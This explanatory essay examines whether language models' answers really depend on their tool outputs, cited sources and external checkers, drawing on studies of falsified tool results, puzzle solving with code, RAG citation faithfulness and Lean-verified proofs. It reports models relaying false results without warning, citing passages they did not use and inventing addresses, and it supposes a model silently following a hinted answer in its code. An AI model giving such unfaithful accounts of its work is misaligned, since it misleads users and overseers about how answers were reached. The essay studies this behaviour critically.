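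Researchers can't tell from a log whether the result of a tool call affected the answer, but they can test this by changing the result, much as Lanham and colleagues changed numbers in traces. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but false results from three tools. In the arithmetic test, they made the interpreter's output too large or too small by a factor of up to two, and sometimes reversed its sign.

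| Tool | False result reached the answer | The same, on questions the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| A second model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models correctly identified Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading falsified search results. Four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, abandoned 33% to 40% of their correct answers in the search test.

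Tool results therefore often determine the answer. That isn't always a fault, since most people would trust a calculator over their own mental arithmetic. But with the interpreter, the false output didn't reach the answer in almost two-thirds of cases, so the model must have got its number some other way. A log that shows a calculation followed by an answer therefore doesn't prove that the answer came from the calculation.

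In some traces, the model questioned the tool's false result and even gave the correct one, but it still passed the false result on to the user without a warning. In those cases, the answer depended on the tool and contradicted the trace.

Many genuine tool calls seem to make no difference to the answer. *ToolGate* (2026) made a model that works with images answer immediately before and after each call. Most calls left the answer unchanged, and the rest spoiled a correct answer about as often as they corrected a wrong one. A call that doesn't change the answer can still be useful, as can a check in a trace.

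### The Apple puzzles with code

In Apple's study, Shojaee and colleagues had models write out every move of each puzzle. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that accuracy collapsed because the models were restricted to text, not because of a limit on reasoning. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested this idea by giving tools to DeepSeek and Qwen models. The table shows how many times DeepSeek-R1 solved Tower of Hanoi in five attempts.

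| How R1 worked | 7 discs | 9 discs | 13 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote out the moves | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept notes and continued over several replies | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrote code and worked through it itself | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrote code and had Python run it | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The third row is the most useful comparison. R1 wrote a method in code, as it did in the fourth row, but then had to carry it out itself, and it failed at 9 discs, as it had without code. The benefit in the fourth row therefore came from Python running the code. R1 could state a general method but couldn't follow it for 511 moves. Apple's critics had suspected this gap between finding a method and executing it. R1 may have remembered the method, though, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginning programmers.

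With Python, the two reasoning models solved every size of the blocks puzzle in all five attempts, while the versions without reasoning solved each size once or twice. All of them had the same interpreter, so the difference came from the programs the models wrote.

The other two puzzles are less informative. R1 with Python reportedly solved River Crossing in four of five attempts at every size up to 13 pairs. But Song and colleagues write that they kept Apple's boat sizes, which make the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs, so there must be a mistake in the set-up or the scoring. No model solved the checkers puzzle, even with three checkers on each side. A simple search program can find the 15-move solution to that version, so either the models wrote bad programs or the scoring was wrong here too.

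Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, ran a larger comparison with puzzles similar to the five cups, in which a model rearranges up to 16 items by swapping neighbours. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the 12 models succeeded 17% to 42% of the time when they wrote out steps and 76% to 94% of the time when they used a program that finds the solution. Because the program solves the entire puzzle, the higher scores measure only whether the model can hand over the problem and copy back the result. The remaining failures came from mistakes in formatting and copying. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a limit in the architecture, partly because training one small model on ideal solutions raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points. A result from one small model is weak evidence for a general limit.

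When a program can't do the whole job, the gains are smaller. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models on competition problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient. Access to an interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. o4-mini improved from 45.1% to 64.4%, while GPT-4.1-mini got slightly worse.

They also had GPT-5 compare solutions that reached the right answer with and without code. It chose the ones without code 52.4% of the time, and generally more often as the number of tool calls grew. The average difference is small, and for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 it chose the solutions with code more often. A typical fault in the solutions with code was to test many numbers with a program and treat the resulting pattern as proved. This fault is predictable because training that rewards only the final answer doesn't penalise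 it.

Tools can also compensate for an architecture's weaknesses. A recurrent network can lose details from a long text because its state has limited capacity. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave such networks a tool that finds earlier passages, and they solved logic problems with 1,000 linked parts after training on smaller ones.

### Translating the question for a solver

One way to make an answer depend on the written steps is to stop the model from answering at all. Faithful CoT, which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023, has two stages, as Young describes. A language model translates the question into Python or into Datalog, a language for logical rules. An ordinary program then runs the translation and produces the answer. For the apple problem, the model might write:

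1. apples = 23
2. apples = apples − 20
3. apples = apples + 6

The solver returns 9. We know without an experiment that changing the 6 to a 7 would make it return 10, because the solver carries out exactly the steps that are written. This makes the second stage faithful by construction.

The first stage has no such guarantee. The model may misread the question. If the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is 12, the model might write "+ 9" in the last line without mentioning the professor in the code. It could also decide on 9 first and then write a program that just prints it. The solver would run any of these programs faithfully, but the code would not show why the model wrote it.

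The translation is still easier to check than an ordinary trace. A reader can compare three lines with the question and notice that a 9 has replaced the 6. However, the method works only for questions that someone can express in code or logic, so it can't be used to judge a historian's explanation of a war.

Program-of-thought, the method behind R1's success with Python in the table above, also takes its answer from the interpreter. Commercial models more often read the output and continue writing, which lets them correct a faulty program or combine several results. But the answer is then no longer guaranteed to follow from the output, because the model may ignore or miscopy it.

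### Whether the model used the source it cites

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on the document. A model can answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to agree, so a correct citation doesn't necessarily show where the answer came from.

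Models can often answer questions from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) switched off retrieval for 3,869 questions written to test search systems, and a DeepSeek model still got 36.65% of them right. When a retrieved passage agrees with what the model remembers, the answer could have come from either.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from its memory. They replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the new value, it had used the passages, and if it gave the old one, it had used its memory.

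| Model | Answers from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% |

In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation, although the passages no longer contained the date. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at detecting these answers.

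The percentages depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.5% when they moved it by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when they moved it by more than a century. An absurd date can make a model distrust a passage it would otherwise have used, so the test partly causes what it measures. The test could also miss cases, because a model that accepts a false date may still have relied on memory when the passage was accurate. In about a quarter of cases, the same model gave the new date but objected that the source seemed wrong, which told the reader about both influences.

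Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether they could change which source a model cited without changing its answer. Asked who plays the Joker in The Dark Knight, a Qwen model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of this answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the article was still available.

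This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Other researchers had built three search agents from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and these did no better. The added words gave the wrong passage some apparent support, and the answer may well have come from the article. The test shows that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but it doesn't show that the model answered from memory.

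These rates are well below the "up to 57%" that Wallat and colleagues reported with a similar test. Khan and Bhuyan object that the earlier study didn't subtract the citations a model would have made anyway. In one version of their own test, models cited 79% to 90% of the altered passages, but they had already cited all of them for something else.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from inside a model, Llama 3.1 8B. The study ran simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied activations between the two runs to see which ones affected the decision to cite. A match between the name in the question and the name in the document had a large effect, while the activations at the answer were not among the most important. The model can apparently decide to cite by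 matching names and produce the answer separately.

Researchers can more easily tell from logs where a model got a page's address. According to *FrontierFinance* (2026), 26.7% of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open during financial research were on sites that its searches hadn't returned, so the model had supplied the addresses from memory. For most other systems the share was below 5%. Remembered addresses failed more often than those found by searching. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 10.7% of the addresses cited by two research agents were invented, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. Readers can catch an invented address by trying to open it, but opening a real page won't show them whether the model used it.

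### Proposing and checking

Kambhampati proposes making language models more reliable by pairing them with checkers. In LLM-Modulo (2024), a scheme he developed with colleagues, a model generates a plan and external programs test it for errors. If they find any, the system adds their feedback to the prompt and the model tries again. The guarantee comes from the programs that test the plan, so users don't have to trust the model's reasoning.

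Suppose each suggestion has an independent chance p of being right. A sound checker ensures that the system accepts only correct suggestions, whatever the value of p, but the system needs 1/p attempts on average, which is 50 if p is 2% and a million if p is one in a million. Random text would almost never form a valid proof, so a system that finds one in a reasonable number of attempts depends heavily on the model's suggestions. The checker also contributes to the search to the extent that its criticisms raise p on later attempts.

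AlphaProof Nexus applies this approach to mathematics, with Lean as the checker. *h1* (2026) describes the system as editing marked regions of a Lean file, which contain either the proof or values in the statement, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. *Eureka* (2026) reports that the system resolved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic loop that alternated between a model's attempts and Lean's checks solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. The more elaborate design therefore saved money but wasn't needed to solve these problems.

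*Eureka* describes a similar service built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with no special training for the task. The service proved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. Generating text took 86% of the running time, and checking proofs in Lean took 9%.

When Lean accepts a proof, the proof is valid for the statement in the file, but that statement can be a mistranslation of the original problem. Lean ignores comments, so an English explanation beside a step may be wrong or unrelated to how the model found the step. If Lean fails to accept a proof, that doesn't always mean the proof is wrong. Every attempt by *h1* at one Erdős problem ended because Lean ran out of time.

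Finding a proof and certifying it can also be separate steps. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes ordinary mathematical prose, solved the main case of an Erdős problem from 1980. *LeanMarathon*'s system later translated the paper into 8,513 lines of Lean.

### Gary Marcus and the combined system

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs to combine neural networks, which learn well but generalise badly, with symbolic programs, which generalise well but learn badly. In July 2025, he argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that he had been proved right. He counts a language model that calls a Python interpreter as such a combination, because the interpreter applies explicit rules to symbols. He pointed out that the models Apple tested had failed at Tower of Hanoi when they couldn't use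 code, and that another group had got much better results by letting models use it.

Marcus's main evidence was Grok 4's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions. Scientific American reports that the model scored 25.4% without tools, 38.6% with them, and 44.4% in a version that also used several agents. Marcus saw in these results diminishing returns from larger networks and a dramatic gain from symbolic tools. But the tools included web search as well as a code interpreter, and looking up a fact isn't symbolic reasoning, so we can't tell from the overall gain how much the interpreter contributed.

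Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, make the broader case against relying on scale alone. Others disagree, including Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award. He told Nature, in an article carried by Scientific American, that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake", because he thinks general methods that learn eventually do better.

One reply to Marcus is that the interpreter only runs the code it is given. The model still has to choose recursion when a puzzle calls for it and reject output that answers the wrong question. On the blocks puzzle, reasoning models did far better than non-reasoning models with the same access to Python. Marcus could accept all of this, since he never proposed doing without the network. But it counts against the stronger claim that the symbolic part does the reasoning and the network only passes information to it.

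Another reply is that models now do well without tools. In Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scored 67.5% without code, more than any of the other six models scored with it, and using code raised GPT-5's score by only 4.4 points. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model found the unit distance proof without Lean. If so, a network can do original mathematics without a symbolic checker, although that doesn't show it could do so reliably.

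Symbolic software can also contribute during training. Marcus suspects that companies train models on the output of rule-based programs, and DeepSeek reports that it used programs to grade R1's answers. R1 can therefore solve an algebra problem without any tool, but with a network that a symbolic checker helped to train.
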